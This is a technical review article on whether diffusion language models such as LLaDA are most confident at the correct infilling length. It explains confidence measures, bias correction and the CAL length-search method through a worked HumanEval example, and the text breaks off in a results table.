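# Does model confidence peak at the correct answer length? Evidence on self-consistency as a signal of correctness in generative models

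## What confidence and correct length mean for a generative model

A generative language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by choosing among the likely ones. Researchers have long tried to read these probabilities as confidence, hoping that more probable outputs are also more likely to be right. Recent work applies this idea to length. Some diffusion language models, which fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right, are most confident when the blank is the same length as the reference answer.

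In *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly*, Liu, Yang and Su (2026) gave LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, a short Python function with one line missing. The function loops over all pairs of numbers in a list to check whether any two are closer together than a given threshold. The missing line, `distance = abs(elem - elem2)`, computes the distance between the two numbers in a pair. It is ten tokens long, including its line break. A token is a word, word fragment or symbol that a model handles as one unit.

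Someone must set the number of tokens in the gap before LLaDA can start filling it. With four tokens, its first prediction is only `distance =`. With eight, it is `distance = elem - elem2`. With ten, it is the original line, and with eleven, it is the original line plus an extra line break. With fourteen, it is `distance = abs distance abs abs(elem - elem2)`, which is not valid Python.

The eight-token answer is valid Python and reads naturally, but it is wrong. The loop visits each pair in both orders, so without the absolute value, one of the two differences is always zero or negative. For any positive threshold, the function therefore returns `True` for every list of two or more numbers. Whether the model's confidence would have indicated the error depends on what "confidence" measures and what counts as the correct length.

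### Two kinds of language model

Most well-known language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate one token at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it. The vocabulary includes an end-of-text token, and generation stops when the model produces it, so nobody has to choose the length beforehand.

A model that predicts each token only from earlier text can learn to fill a gap, or infill, if its training documents are rearranged. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, cut training documents into three pieces and moved the middle piece to the end. A model trained this way reads the text before the gap (the prefix) and the text after it (the suffix), then writes the middle until it produces the end-of-text token. If the model doesn't produce that token within a reasonable number of tokens, it often has difficulty joining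 the two sides, and the output tends to be worse.

A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in masked tokens. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA this way. For each text, they drew a random masking rate between 0 and 1, replaced tokens with a mask symbol at that rate, and trained the network to predict the originals from the tokens still visible on either side. To generate text, the model starts with a row of masks and predicts all the tokens at once. It keeps some predictions, masks the rest again (in one common variant, those with the lowest probability), and repeats until no masks remain.

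The number of masks must be set at the start. This does little harm in chat, because Nie and colleagues padded short training answers with end-of-text tokens, and the model can fill surplus positions the same way. But Liu and colleagues point out that standard training gives no signal for ending or padding within a masked span, so when the model fills a gap in existing text, it puts text in every position.

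This limit comes from the standard design, not from diffusion itself. *DreamOn* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes existing models to use two special tokens. One becomes two masks and the other deletes its own position, so the gap can grow or shrink as the model fills it.

### Measures of confidence

For an autoregressive model, the most direct measure is sequence probability, the probability of the whole output. With a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, it is the product of the token probabilities:

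$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

No factor exceeds 1, so adding a token can never raise the product and nearly always lowers it. To compare outputs of different lengths, researchers often take the mean log-probability per token instead. With $y_{<t}$ for all the tokens before the $t$-th, it is:

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

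Raising $e$ to the mean token log-probability gives the geometric mean of the $T$ token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) write this as $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$ in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

These quantities are harder to obtain for diffusion models. They have no left-to-right chain of predictions to multiply, and Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, note that their exact likelihood is generally infeasible to compute. Training uses a bound on the likelihood instead. One can estimate that bound for a finished text by masking random parts of it many times and averaging how well the model recovers them.

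Reading off the probabilities of a finished text does not work either. *Predict, Don't Iterate* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that once a token is in place, the model receives it as input, so its output at that position is no longer a prediction. Masking each token in turn would solve this, but it would require one run of the network per token.

Liu and colleagues used something much cheaper, average top-token probability. They ran the network once on a gap of $L$ masks, took the highest probability at each position over the whole vocabulary $V$, and averaged:

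$$\Phi(L) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{j=1}^{L} \max_{v \in V} p_j(v)$$

First-step confidence is this measure computed on the fully masked gap. No text exists yet at that point, so the confidence applies to a length rather than to a particular answer. It also treats each position separately, which can mislead. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that fills two positions at once and writes "New City", a mixture of "New York" and "Mexico City".

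As a hypothetical example, suppose a two-token gap should hold "New York" with probability 0.40, "Mexico City" with 0.35 and "Kansas City" with 0.25. The most likely token is "New" (0.40) in the first position and "City" (0.60) in the second. Their average probability is 0.50, but "New City" has probability zero.

Agreement between samples needs no access to probabilities at all. One puts the same question to the model $K$ times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and extracts the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$. With $\hat{a}$ as the most frequent answer, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, define the score as the share of samples that give it:

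$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

These measures can disagree about a single question. Suppose an autoregressive model receives "What is 15% of 80?" and can produce only the four texts below. Each word, each number and the end-of-text token counts as one token. Only the first token is uncertain, and every later token has probability 1. The last column gives the share of a very large number of samples that have the same final answer.

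| Output | Tokens | Sequence probability | Mean log-probability | Average top-token probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8" | 2 | 0.30 | −0.60 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| "12" | 2 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| "It is 12" | 4 | 0.25 | −0.35 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| "The answer is 16" | 5 | 0.20 | −0.32 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

Sequence probability is highest for "8". Mean log-probability is highest for "The answer is 16", because the average includes four certain tokens that offset the one doubtful token. Average top-token probability is also highest for that text, and it gives "8" and "12" the same score because it records the highest probability at each position, whichever token the model wrote. Agreement is highest for 12, the correct answer, because two wordings of it are counted together.

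The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that agreement is a better guide to correctness than sequence probability, though. If the same four probabilities belonged to the question "What is 10% of 80?", the answer with the highest sequence probability would be right, and the one with the most agreement would be wrong.

### Peak, ranking and calibration

People who say that a model's confidence "tracks correctness" may mean any of three things.

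They may mean that, of all the answers the model could have written to one question, the correct one gets the highest confidence score.

Or they may mean that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, usually across many questions with one answer each. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

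The remaining possibility is calibration, where confidence equals the rate of being right, so about 80% of answers with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Calibration only makes sense for a score that can be read as a probability of correctness, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that a score built from token probabilities may not be one. A token probability measures how likely a token is to come next, so a true statement can score low if its wording is unusual.

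A confidence score can be well calibrated but fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify which answers are right, so its AUROC is 0.5 (ties count as half a win). A model that gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, with half its answers right, has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated, because all the answers it scores at 0.98 are wrong.

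Good ranking also does not guarantee that confidence peaks at the correct answer. Suppose a model answers two questions. On the easy one, its top-scoring answer is right and scores 0.9. On the hard one, its top-scoring answer is wrong and scores 0.5, while the correct answer scores only 0.2. AUROC over the two answers the model gives is 1, because the right answer scores higher than the wrong one, but confidence on the hard question still peaks at a wrong answer.

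The reverse can also happen. Suppose the right candidate scores 0.9 and the wrong one 0.8 on one question, and the right one scores 0.4 and the wrong one 0.3 on another. The score peaks at the right answer on both questions. But when the four candidates are pooled, the right candidate scores higher in only three of the four right-wrong pairings, because 0.4 is lower than 0.8.

A confidence score may predict correctness across questions merely because it is low on hard ones, which doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, therefore measure comparisons across questions separately from comparisons among repeated answers to one question. They start from an intuition they call too simple, that correct text should be more probable because models learn from mostly correct text.

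A peak over gap lengths is a weaker property than any of these, because many ten-token strings are wrong even if first-step confidence is highest at ten tokens.

### Consistency, correctness and the reference length

The word "consistency" has two meanings in this literature. Liu and colleagues use it to mean that a middle segment fits the text around it. Xu and colleagues divide this meaning into how coherent the segment is internally and how naturally the suffix follows from it. In *self-consistency*, a method from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), the word means that repeated samples reach the same answer.

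Neither fit nor agreement guarantees that an answer is correct. The faulty line `distance = elem - elem2` fits the surrounding code very well because it defines the variable that the next line needs, and the program runs. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) states the assumption behind using agreement, which is that several lines of reasoning lead to the right answer while mistaken ones lead to different answers. This assumption may not hold, since a model that has learned a mistake thoroughly can repeat it in every sample.

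Checking whether an output is correct requires a test from outside the model. For code, this is usually a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming problems with unit tests, and scored models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes. Pass@1 is the share of tasks whose first generated solution passes.

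Passing tests is only a proxy for being correct. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) used a much more demanding set of tests on the same problems, and Pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% because some of the code that had passed the original tests was wrong.

The infilling benchmark in Bavarian and colleagues' paper is built by deleting parts of HumanEval's reference solutions, which gives 1,033 single-line and 5,815 multi-line gaps. Each gap has a reference length, the number of tokens in the deleted text. Papers often call this the "oracle length" or "ground-truth length", but a correct answer can have a different length. For example, `distance = max(elem, elem2) - min(elem, elem2)` is longer than the original line and just as correct. LLaDA's eleven-token version, with its extra line break, also works. The unit tests accept all of these, so Pass@1 does not require the reference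 length, whereas a measure of length error penalises any difference from it.

The reference length also depends on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. For the single-line tasks, Liu and colleagues count an average of 9.5 tokens with LLaDA's tokenizer and 8.6 with the tokenizers of DiffuCoder and DreamCoder, two other diffusion models. Correct length is even less well defined in ordinary prose, because a gap in a story may have many good completions of different lengths. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense similarly argue that when many answers are valid, there is no single target sequence whose probability one could measure.

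Still, the reference length matters. On the single-line tasks, the base version of LLaDA averaged a Pass@1 of 44.5% over fixed gaps of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens. When Liu and colleagues supplied the reference length for each task, Pass@1 reached 87.6%. The other 12.4% of tasks failed even with a gap of the reference length.

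## The confidence peak at the reference length in diffusion language models

Diffusion models have some information about length before they generate any text. *Beyond Fixed* (2025) found such signals in chat, and its method infers one from the probability of the end-of-text token. Because these models rarely predict that token when filling a gap, Liu and colleagues instead measured first-step confidence, varying the number of masks while keeping the surrounding code fixed.

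The researchers found that first-step confidence has a local maximum, which they call the "Oracle Peak", close to the reference length. They also found that confidence is generally higher for short gaps, whatever text belongs in them, and that this length bias is often strong enough to hide the peak.

### Measuring the peak and correcting for length

Liu and colleagues ran the base version of LLaDA on 100 single-line tasks drawn at random from the HumanEval-Infilling benchmark. Because each task has its own reference length $L^*$, they plotted confidence against the difference $L - L^*$ and averaged over the tasks. The averaged curve has a peak at zero on top of a downward slope, so gaps that are too short score well above gaps that are too long by the same amount. When the gap is more than about ten tokens off, random fluctuations obscure the peak.

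To estimate the slope, they ran each task with gaps of 1, 2, 4, 6, 12, 16, 24, 32, 48, 64, 96 and 128 tokens. They threw away every measurement within four tokens of the task's own reference length, so that the peak would not raise the estimate. Then they fitted a curve to the rest:

$$B(L) = 1.00\,e^{-1.77L} + 0.56\,e^{-0.06L} + 0.24$$

The first term adds 0.17 for a gap of one token, 0.03 for two and almost nothing after that. The second term halves about every 11.6 tokens, and the constant is the level that confidence approaches as gaps get longer. The curve gives an expected confidence of 0.94 for one token, 0.55 for ten, 0.32 for 32 and 0.24 for 128.

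The correction is a division:

$$\Phi_c(L) = \frac{\Phi(L)}{B(L)}$$

A value of 1 means that confidence is ordinary for a gap of that length. Liu and colleagues call the result "calibrated" confidence, but "bias-corrected" is a better name because the result is not a probability and often exceeds 1. After the division, the averaged curve is roughly symmetrical around the reference length, and the bump at zero becomes its highest point.

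They describe $B(L)$ as the confidence to expect under "a zero-information prior". This is a stretch, because the model still sees the real code on both sides of the masked gap. $B(L)$ is the average confidence at wrong lengths in real code. The exclusion rule also means that different tasks contribute at different lengths. At six tokens, for example, only tasks with a reference length of one token or at least eleven remain. If long lines of code are easier or harder to predict than short ones, some of that difference ends up in the curve. There are also no measurements between 6 and 12 tokens, so the curve is interpolated where the correction matters most, around the average reference length of 9.5.

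Dividing by $B(L)$ also caps the corrected score at $1/B(L)$, because raw confidence cannot exceed 1. The cap is 1.07 for one token, 1.83 for ten and 3.1 for 32. A ten-token gap with a raw confidence of only 0.59 therefore scores higher than a one-token gap about which the model is completely certain. This is reasonable if certainty about very short gaps carries little information, but the correction probably also misses some answers that really are one token long.

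### One missing line at different lengths

The function with the missing line `distance = abs(elem - elem2)` is task HumanEval/0/L3 in the benchmark. Liu and colleagues list the first prediction and the confidence for every gap length from 1 to 21 tokens. For this case, they used the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA with the bias curve they had fitted on the base version. The table below omits the line break at the end of each prediction.

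| Gap length | First prediction | Raw confidence | $B(L)$ | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (only a line break) | 1.000 | 0.938 | 1.066 |
| 4 | `distance =` | 0.956 | 0.681 | 1.403 |
| 5 | `distance = elem` | 0.941 | 0.655 | 1.437 |
| 6 | `distance = elem2` | 0.926 | 0.631 | 1.468 |
| 7 | `distance = abs(elem2` | 0.820 | 0.608 | 1.348 |
| 8 | `distance = elem - elem2` | 0.979 | 0.587 | 1.669 |
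| 9 | `distance = abs(elem elem2)` | 0.790 | 0.566 | 1.395 |
| 10 | `distance = abs(elem - elem2)` | 0.997 | 0.547 | 1.821 |
| 11 | the same line and surplus white space | 0.886 | 0.529 | 1.674 |
| 12 | `distance = abs(elem abs -2 elemabs)` | 0.604 | 0.513 | 1.179 |

At ten tokens, the first term of the bias curve vanishes, and the bias is $0.56 \times e^{-0.6} + 0.24 = 0.307 + 0.24 = 0.547$. Dividing 0.997 by 0.547 gives a corrected score of about 1.82. At one token, the three terms are 0.1703, 0.5274 and 0.24, so the bias is 0.938 and the corrected score is 1.066.

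Raw confidence is highest for a gap of one token. The model would fill that gap with only a line break, and the program would crash on the next line because `distance` would have no value. The ten-token gap ranks second, just 0.003 lower, and is clearly first after the correction.

The score is much worse at telling right lines from wrong ones. The faulty eight-token line scores 1.669 and the working eleven-token line scores 1.674, a difference too small to show which line works.

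The peak at ten tokens is a local maximum with other local maxima near it. Corrected confidence drops at seven and nine tokens, where the predictions are not valid Python, and rises again at eight and ten. Between 12 and 21 tokens it ranges from 0.88 to 1.18, with a small bump at 16 and 17, and doesn't climb steadily as the length approaches ten.

### Why short gaps score higher

Liu and colleagues attribute the length bias to the surrounding text. In a longer gap, the prefix and suffix constrain each position less on average, and the model is unsure about more positions. Unlike sequence probability, average confidence does not automatically fall with length, so the added positions must be less certain than the ones already there.

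Average confidence may fall with length partly because the model is more confident at the ends of the gap than in the middle. *Improved Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models with Position Contrastive Guidance* reports that masked diffusion models are overconfident at the extreme ends of the output. As an illustration, if the first two and last two positions of any gap had a confidence of 0.9 and every other position had 0.24, the average would be 0.57 for eight tokens, 0.41 for 16 and 0.32 for 32. The fitted curve gives 0.59, 0.45 and 0.32. The match is poor at four tokens (0.90 against 0.68), but a fixed boost at the edges is enough to produce most of the decline, whatever the text is about.

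Extra masks may also impair the model directly. *Masks Can Be Distracting* found that diffusion models favour nearby context over distant context, and that adding many mask tokens makes them worse at using context. Its masks came at the end of the input, not in a gap, so applying this result to first-step confidence is a guess.

The bias itself seems well supported. Cheng, Jia and colleagues also treat confidence as biased by length, and their different method for choosing lengths, LR-DLLM, adds an explicit length term to correct it.

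### Why a peak could arise

In its first prediction, the model gives a separate set of probabilities for each position. Ideally, the probability of token $v$ at position $j$ is the total probability of all fillings of length $L$ that have $v$ in that place:

$$p_j(v) = \sum_{y:\,|y|=L,\; y_j=v} p(y \mid L, \text{prefix}, \text{suffix})$$

If one filling dominates, every position has one dominant token, and average confidence is high. If several fillings compete, the probabilities spread out.

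Fillings can split the probability at each position even when they contain almost the same words. Suppose the only sensible text for a gap is four tokens long, A B C D. With four masks, each token has a probability of 1, so the average is 1. With five masks, the model has to add a token, say a blank, which is equally likely to come at the start or the end. The first position is then a blank or A, the second is A or B, and so on, with a probability of 0.5 for each option. The average falls to 0.5, even though the model is unsure only about where the text goes. If the blank could only come at the end, the average would stay at 1.

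This would explain a peak because the tokens fit in one arrangement at the right length, while at nearby lengths something could be added or dropped in different places, which blurs the probabilities at many positions at once. It would also explain garbled predictions such as `distance = abs(elem abs -2 elemabs)`, where each position seems to come from a different version of the line. But this account is an inference from the formula. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much of the drop on either side of the peak comes from shifted versions of the same text.

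A high score does guarantee something. Position $j$ differs from its top token with a probability of $1 - \max_v p_j(v)$. The chance that at least one position differs cannot be more than the sum of these, which is $L(1 - \Phi(L))$. If $y^*$ is the text made of all the top tokens, then:

$$p(y^* \mid L, \text{prefix}, \text{suffix}) \ge 1 - L\,(1 - \Phi(L))$$

This holds if the separate probabilities belong to one consistent distribution over whole fillings, which a trained network only approximates. The bound is $1 - 10 \times 0.003 = 0.97$ for the ten-token gap and $1 - 8 \times 0.021 = 0.83$ for the eight-token gap. Given an eight-token gap, the model therefore assigns at least 83% of its probability to a wrong line. For eleven tokens the bound is below zero and so uninformative, although the prediction there works.

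All of these probabilities are conditional on the length. During training, the number of masks in a gap always equals the number of missing tokens, so the model learns which texts fit a gap of a given size, but not how common that size is.

The difference can be large. Suppose that in 95% of texts the gap in "The prize went to ___" holds a one-token surname, and that the most common surname accounts for 5% of these. In the other 5% of texts, the gap holds the phrase "no one at all", and no other four-token filling ever occurs. A perfect model would have a first-step confidence of 0.05 for one token and 1 for four tokens. Choosing the length by confidence would therefore select the four-token gap, even though one-token answers are 19 times as common. The bias correction would only widen the difference. First-step confidence measures how few ways there are to fill a gap of a given length, so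 it is a good guide to length only when the right length also has the fewest options.

### Evidence that position matters

The explanation above assumes that the model ties each token to a particular place in the gap. Xu and colleagues demonstrate this. Models like LLaDA receive the order of the text as a position number for each token. These numbers are normally consecutive, but one can change them without changing the tokens.

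In one example, a text says that one person has 13 books and another has 23, and the gap should hold the total. LLaDA represents "36" as two tokens, "3" and "6". With two masks and normal position numbering, it fills in "36". In two further tests, the text had a single mask, but the numbering left room for two. The model predicted "3" when the unused number lay between the mask and the suffix, and "6" when it lay between the prefix and the mask. Only the position numbers differed between these two tests, and each time the model predicted the digit that belonged at the mask's position.

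This example is a single sentence, and it shows a change in the predicted token rather than measuring confidence. Xu and colleagues also tested the numbering more widely, generating candidates of five neighbouring lengths at once on the single-line HumanEval tasks. When the numbering left a gap before or after a candidate, the candidates passed their tests 28% to 32% of the time on average, compared with 53% when each was decoded by itself with normal numbering.

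They also tried stretching or squeezing the position numbers so that every candidate reached from the prefix to the suffix. This often produces fractional positions, yet 52% still passed. The model therefore seems to depend much more on the positions reaching the text on both sides than on their exact spacing inside the gap. That fits the blurring account, but it also shows that the model is more flexible about positions than a simple row of numbered slots would suggest.

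Positions matter so much partly because of how the model is trained. The usual loss, cross-entropy, penalises the model at each position separately for giving low probability to the exact token that belongs there, so an otherwise perfect text that starts one place late is wrong at nearly every position. When the model is uncertain between two alignments, it minimises its expected loss by dividing its probability between them.

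*Reconsidering Positional Supervision in Masked Diffusion Language Model Training* tested how sensitive the resulting models are to small position shifts by moving some tokens one position while LLaDA generated answers to Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended chat prompts. Moving as few as 1% of the tokens made the answers lose substantially more often to answers generated without the shifts. This concerns errors that build up over many decoding steps, whereas first-step confidence involves only one. *Improved Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models with Position Contrastive Guidance* addresses the blurring more directly, reporting that when these models are uncertain, they give tokens similar probabilities at every position.

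### Completeness or a good fit with the suffix

Liu and colleagues interpret the peak more ambitiously, writing that diffusion models "can discriminate semantic completeness at the very onset of denoising" and that confidence is highest when the gap matches the true answer in information content. They don't measure information content, though, and the worked example supports only a weak version of the claim.

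Confidence falls at seven and nine tokens, where the predicted line is broken, so it may reflect whether a complete statement fits the gap. But the unfinished `distance =` has a higher raw confidence (0.956) than the finished `distance = elem2` (0.926), and their order reverses only after the correction. `distance = elem - elem2` is a complete statement but doesn't do what the function needs, so if "semantic" refers to what the code is supposed to compute, the score did not capture it here.

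They also argue that the average works well because diffusion models handle the joint probability of all tokens "holistically". The first prediction does use the whole context, but, as the "New City" example showed, averaging over separate positions doesn't measure whether the most likely tokens make sense together.

In *The Confidence Paradox*, Li, Liu and Zhang (2026) interpreted a related score more cautiously. They let LLaDA finish an answer, ran the network once more on the completed text, and averaged the probabilities of its tokens. They concluded that this average is more a sign of "structural consistency", meaning that the parts of a solution agree with each other, than a probability of being right. It separated right from wrong answers well on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (AUROC 0.826), but hardly at all on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA (0.533). This makes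 sense if the score reacts to contradictions, because a wrong name in a one-line answer contradicts nothing around it. The same reasoning would apply only loosely to the wrong eight-token line, because first-step confidence is measured before there is any text to be consistent.

A simpler possibility is that the peak reflects how well the end of the gap lines up with the suffix. Text after a gap greatly reduces uncertainty. *Conditional Inference Mismatch in Structured Diffusion Language Models* makes the general point that predictions that can use later text are less uncertain than predictions from the prefix alone.

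That lower uncertainty is not always justified. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Misleads*, put the words "The answer is" near the end of a 256-token space before LLaDA began to solve a GSM8K problem. Although these words contain no information about the problem, the model's predictions next to them became highly confident, and a disproportionate share of the tokens it fixed in the first 15% of steps were close to them. The model often settled on an answer before writing the reasoning. When Park and colleagues reduced the confidence scores near the inserted words early on, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 76.9%.

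A fixed suffix can therefore create confidence that the content doesn't warrant. This alone would explain the length bias better than it explains the peak, since the suffix is there at every gap length and a constant boost favours short gaps. A peak requires something that changes when the length is right, and one candidate is the join between the filled gap and the suffix. The missing line in the worked case must end just before `if distance < threshold`, and at the right length the closing bracket and line break fall where both the prefix and the suffix make them likely. Liu and colleagues always left the prefix and suffix in place, so their results cannot separate the effect of the join from the effect of the content. They could have done so by measuring the peak with the suffix removed or replaced by an unrelated one.

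### What the average can hide

The curve with the clear peak is an average over 100 tasks, aligned by their reference lengths. Such an average can peak clearly at the reference length even if most of the individual curves do not. In a hypothetical set of ten tasks, four have a corrected confidence of 1.8 at the reference length and 1.0 everywhere else. The other six have 1.8 at one wrong length, different for each task, and 1.0 everywhere else. The average is then 1.32 at the reference length and 1.08 at each of the six wrong lengths.

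Liu and colleagues call the peak "significant and stable" but do not report how many individual tasks have their maximum at the reference length. Xu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They reran CAL, the search method that Liu and colleagues built on corrected confidence. Starting from four tokens, CAL ended within one token of the reference length in 58% of the single-line tasks. A search can stop before it reaches the maximum, so this is not a count of the tasks that peak at the reference length, but it suggests that many individual tasks have a less clear peak there than the average curve does.

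### Code, prose and other models

Liu and colleagues' method also helped with short stories, computer science abstracts and Yelp reviews, but less than with code. They attribute the difference to code's strict syntax and fixed variable names, which leave few ways to fill a gap. A sentence may have many good completions of different lengths, which spreads out the probabilities and lowers the peak. This agrees with the idea that the score measures how few options there are.

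However, they infer the lower peak from the smaller improvement, and the peak they plot is for code. The improvements in code and prose are also hard to compare, because unit tests accept any code that works, while the prose scores count how many words or word sequences the output shares with the original text. A good completion in different words scores poorly, so a method could find a suitable length and still improve the score only slightly.

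The paper describes the peak in prose as "less prominent" in its main discussion, but says in an appendix that confidence changes more smoothly with length in natural language, which makes the peak easier to find. These could both be true if the peak is low and broad, with no other local peaks around it. But the gaps in these tests were only 2 to 8 tokens long, and the searches started from 2, 4 or 8. No search began more than six tokens from the correct length, so prose may have looked easy only because the range was narrow.

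From these tests, Liu and colleagues conclude that the peak is "a fundamental semantic property" of diffusion language models and that the length bias is "universal". Their main evidence is that the curve fitted to one model on 100 Python tasks also improved the search on other models and on prose. This is a weak test of the curve, because confidence falls with length in all these settings, so dividing by any function that falls at about the right rate would help. Showing that the bias is the same everywhere would require fitting the curve separately for each model and comparing the results.

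The rerun by Xu and colleagues is the broadest outside check. It covered five models from the LLaDA and Dream families and eight benchmarks, including a second set of Python problems (MBPP), Java, C and C++, Wikipedia articles and abstracts from research papers. CAL beat fixed-length gaps in every combination they tested, averaged over four starting lengths. This suggests that first-step confidence is connected with length outside HumanEval too. But they did not plot confidence against length again, so the evidence for the peak itself still comes from the original measurements. They also say that CAL re-estimates its confidence curve from about 2,000 samples for each setting. If they did this in the rerun, their results don't show that a single curve works for all models.

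### Whether the model remembers the answer

HumanEval and its reference solutions have been public since 2021, so language models may have been trained on them. A model that had memorised the line `distance = abs(elem - elem2)` would behave much like LLaDA in the worked case. It would be almost certain about every token when the gap has room for exactly that line, and less certain otherwise. The peak would then show recall of one text and be weak evidence about the length the context requires.

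The other results make it unlikely that memorization explains everything. LLaDA was nearly as confident in the eight-token line, even though it is not the reference solution. CAL also worked on Java and C++ versions of the problems, and on Yelp reviews, which a model is less likely to know word for word. Memorization may still be part of why the peak is so sharp in HumanEval. It may also have affected other tests, because MBPP is public, Wikipedia is a standard source of training text, and the Java and C++ tasks are translations of well-known Python problems.

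The weaker peak in prose could have the same cause. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the freedom of natural language, but a model would also be less certain about a random review than about a famous benchmark. One could distinguish these explanations by measuring the peak on code written after the model's training ended, or on HumanEval functions with new variable names and a different structure. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report such a test.

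## How accurately the peak and other internal signals find the length

The averaged peak is useful in practice only if a method can find it for a single task whose reference length is unknown. Liu and colleagues' search method, CAL (Calibrated Adaptive Length), tries different gap lengths and keeps the one with the highest bias-corrected confidence. It greatly improves code infilling when it starts near the right length but helps very little when it starts far away. Other methods infer the length from different internal signals or train the model to change the length on its own.

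### How CAL searches

The user picks a starting length. CAL runs the model once on a fully masked gap of that length and computes the corrected confidence. It then adds one mask at a time and repeats the measurement, keeping track of the best length so far. After $D$ scores in a row fail to beat the best one, CAL goes back to the starting length and searches downwards in the same way. The model then fills a gap of the best length over the usual many steps. Liu and colleagues set $D$, the tolerance, to 4 for code and 2 for prose.

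The missing line `distance = abs(elem - elem2)` shows why the tolerance matters. From a start of four tokens, the score rises to 1.468 at six tokens, dips at seven, rises at eight, dips at nine and reaches 1.821 at ten. With a tolerance of 4, CAL continues past both dips, stops searching longer lengths at 14 tokens, checks three, two and one, and returns ten after 14 runs of the network. With a tolerance of 1, it would stop at the first dip and return six tokens, where the model's first prediction is the wrong line `distance = elem2`.

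CAL also finds the right length when it starts at 16 tokens, but only narrowly. Searching upward, it finds a slightly better score at 17 tokens (1.177), then four worse ones. Searching downward, it scores 15, 14 and 13 tokens all below 1.177, so one more failure would end the search. The 12-token gap scores 1.179, which resets the failure count and lets the search continue to ten. If that score had been 0.003 lower, CAL would have returned 17.

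Liu and colleagues also varied the tolerance across the single-line tasks, using LLaDA's base version and a starting length of eight tokens. Pass@1 was 71.4% with a tolerance of 2, 73.1% with 3, and 74.4% with 4 or 5. With a tolerance of 2, checking only every second length lowered pass@1 from 71.4% to 65.9%, so an error of a single token often matters in code.

### Results in code and prose

The main results for LLaDA's base version on the single-line tasks depend heavily on the starting length. The table gives Pass@1 in percent.

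| Starting length | Fixed gap | CAL without the bias correction | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.7 | 35.8 | 70.4 |
| 8 | 51.0 | 59.6 | 73.6 |
| 16 | 56.6 | 60.8 | 65.2 |
| 32 | 49.0 | not reported | 52.6 |
| Average | 44.8 | not reported | 65.5 |

The same model reaches 87.6% with the reference length, so CAL closes roughly half the difference in score between an arbitrary fixed gap and the reference length. The table excludes the 100 tasks that Liu and colleagues used to fit the bias curve, while the 87.6% seems to include them. This probably has little effect on the comparison, since the fixed-gap average is 44.5% on one set and 44.8% on the other.

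The paper's headline claim is that CAL improves Pass@1 "by up to 47.7%". This figure is in percentage points, the difference between 70.4 and 22.7 in the first row. It comes from the easiest comparison, a four-token gap that is too short for most of the tasks. Using 16 tokens for every task would give 56.6%. CAL's best result is 17 points higher than that, but its result when starting from 32 tokens is 4 points lower.

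The correction for length bias matters most at short starting lengths, where raw confidence is highest and the search tends to keep a gap that is too short. Liu and colleagues fitted the curve only on LLaDA's base version, but with a start of eight tokens, the correction still added 5.7 to 10.3 points for the three other models they tested.

Gaps of several lines are much harder. CAL raised the average from 15.4% to 24.3% for LLaDA's base version and from 18.4% to 28.4% for DreamCoder, but Wu and colleagues measured 69.0% for DreamCoder on the multi-line tasks with the reference length. The two papers may have used different versions of the model, but that would not explain such a large shortfall. Many of these gaps are probably much longer than CAL's starting lengths, because Wu and colleagues found that DreamCoder's results with fixed gaps kept rising up to 64 tokens, the longest they tried.

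For prose, Liu and colleagues used BLEU-2, which scores the overlap of single words and two-word sequences with the original text from 0 to 100. CAL raised the average score over starting lengths of 2, 4 and 8 tokens from 15.0 to 19.5 for short stories, from 15.3 to 19.6 for computer science abstracts and from 9.9 to 12.0 for Yelp reviews. A sensible fixed length gives most of this improvement. For the stories, a fixed four-token gap scored 18.0, while CAL starting from four tokens scored 19.8. Without the bias correction, CAL scored 16.9, so searching for a length gave a worse result than keeping the four-token gap.

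### How far off the chosen lengths are

Pass@1 measures length only indirectly. Xu and colleagues compared the lengths directly, again using LLaDA's base version on the single-line tasks. The last row of their results is for their own method, PILL, which needs no starting length.

| Method | Mean error in tokens | Within 1 token | Within 3 tokens | Within 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL from 4 | 3.56 | 58% | 71% | 79% |
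| CAL from 8 | 3.71 | 56% | 69% | 78% |
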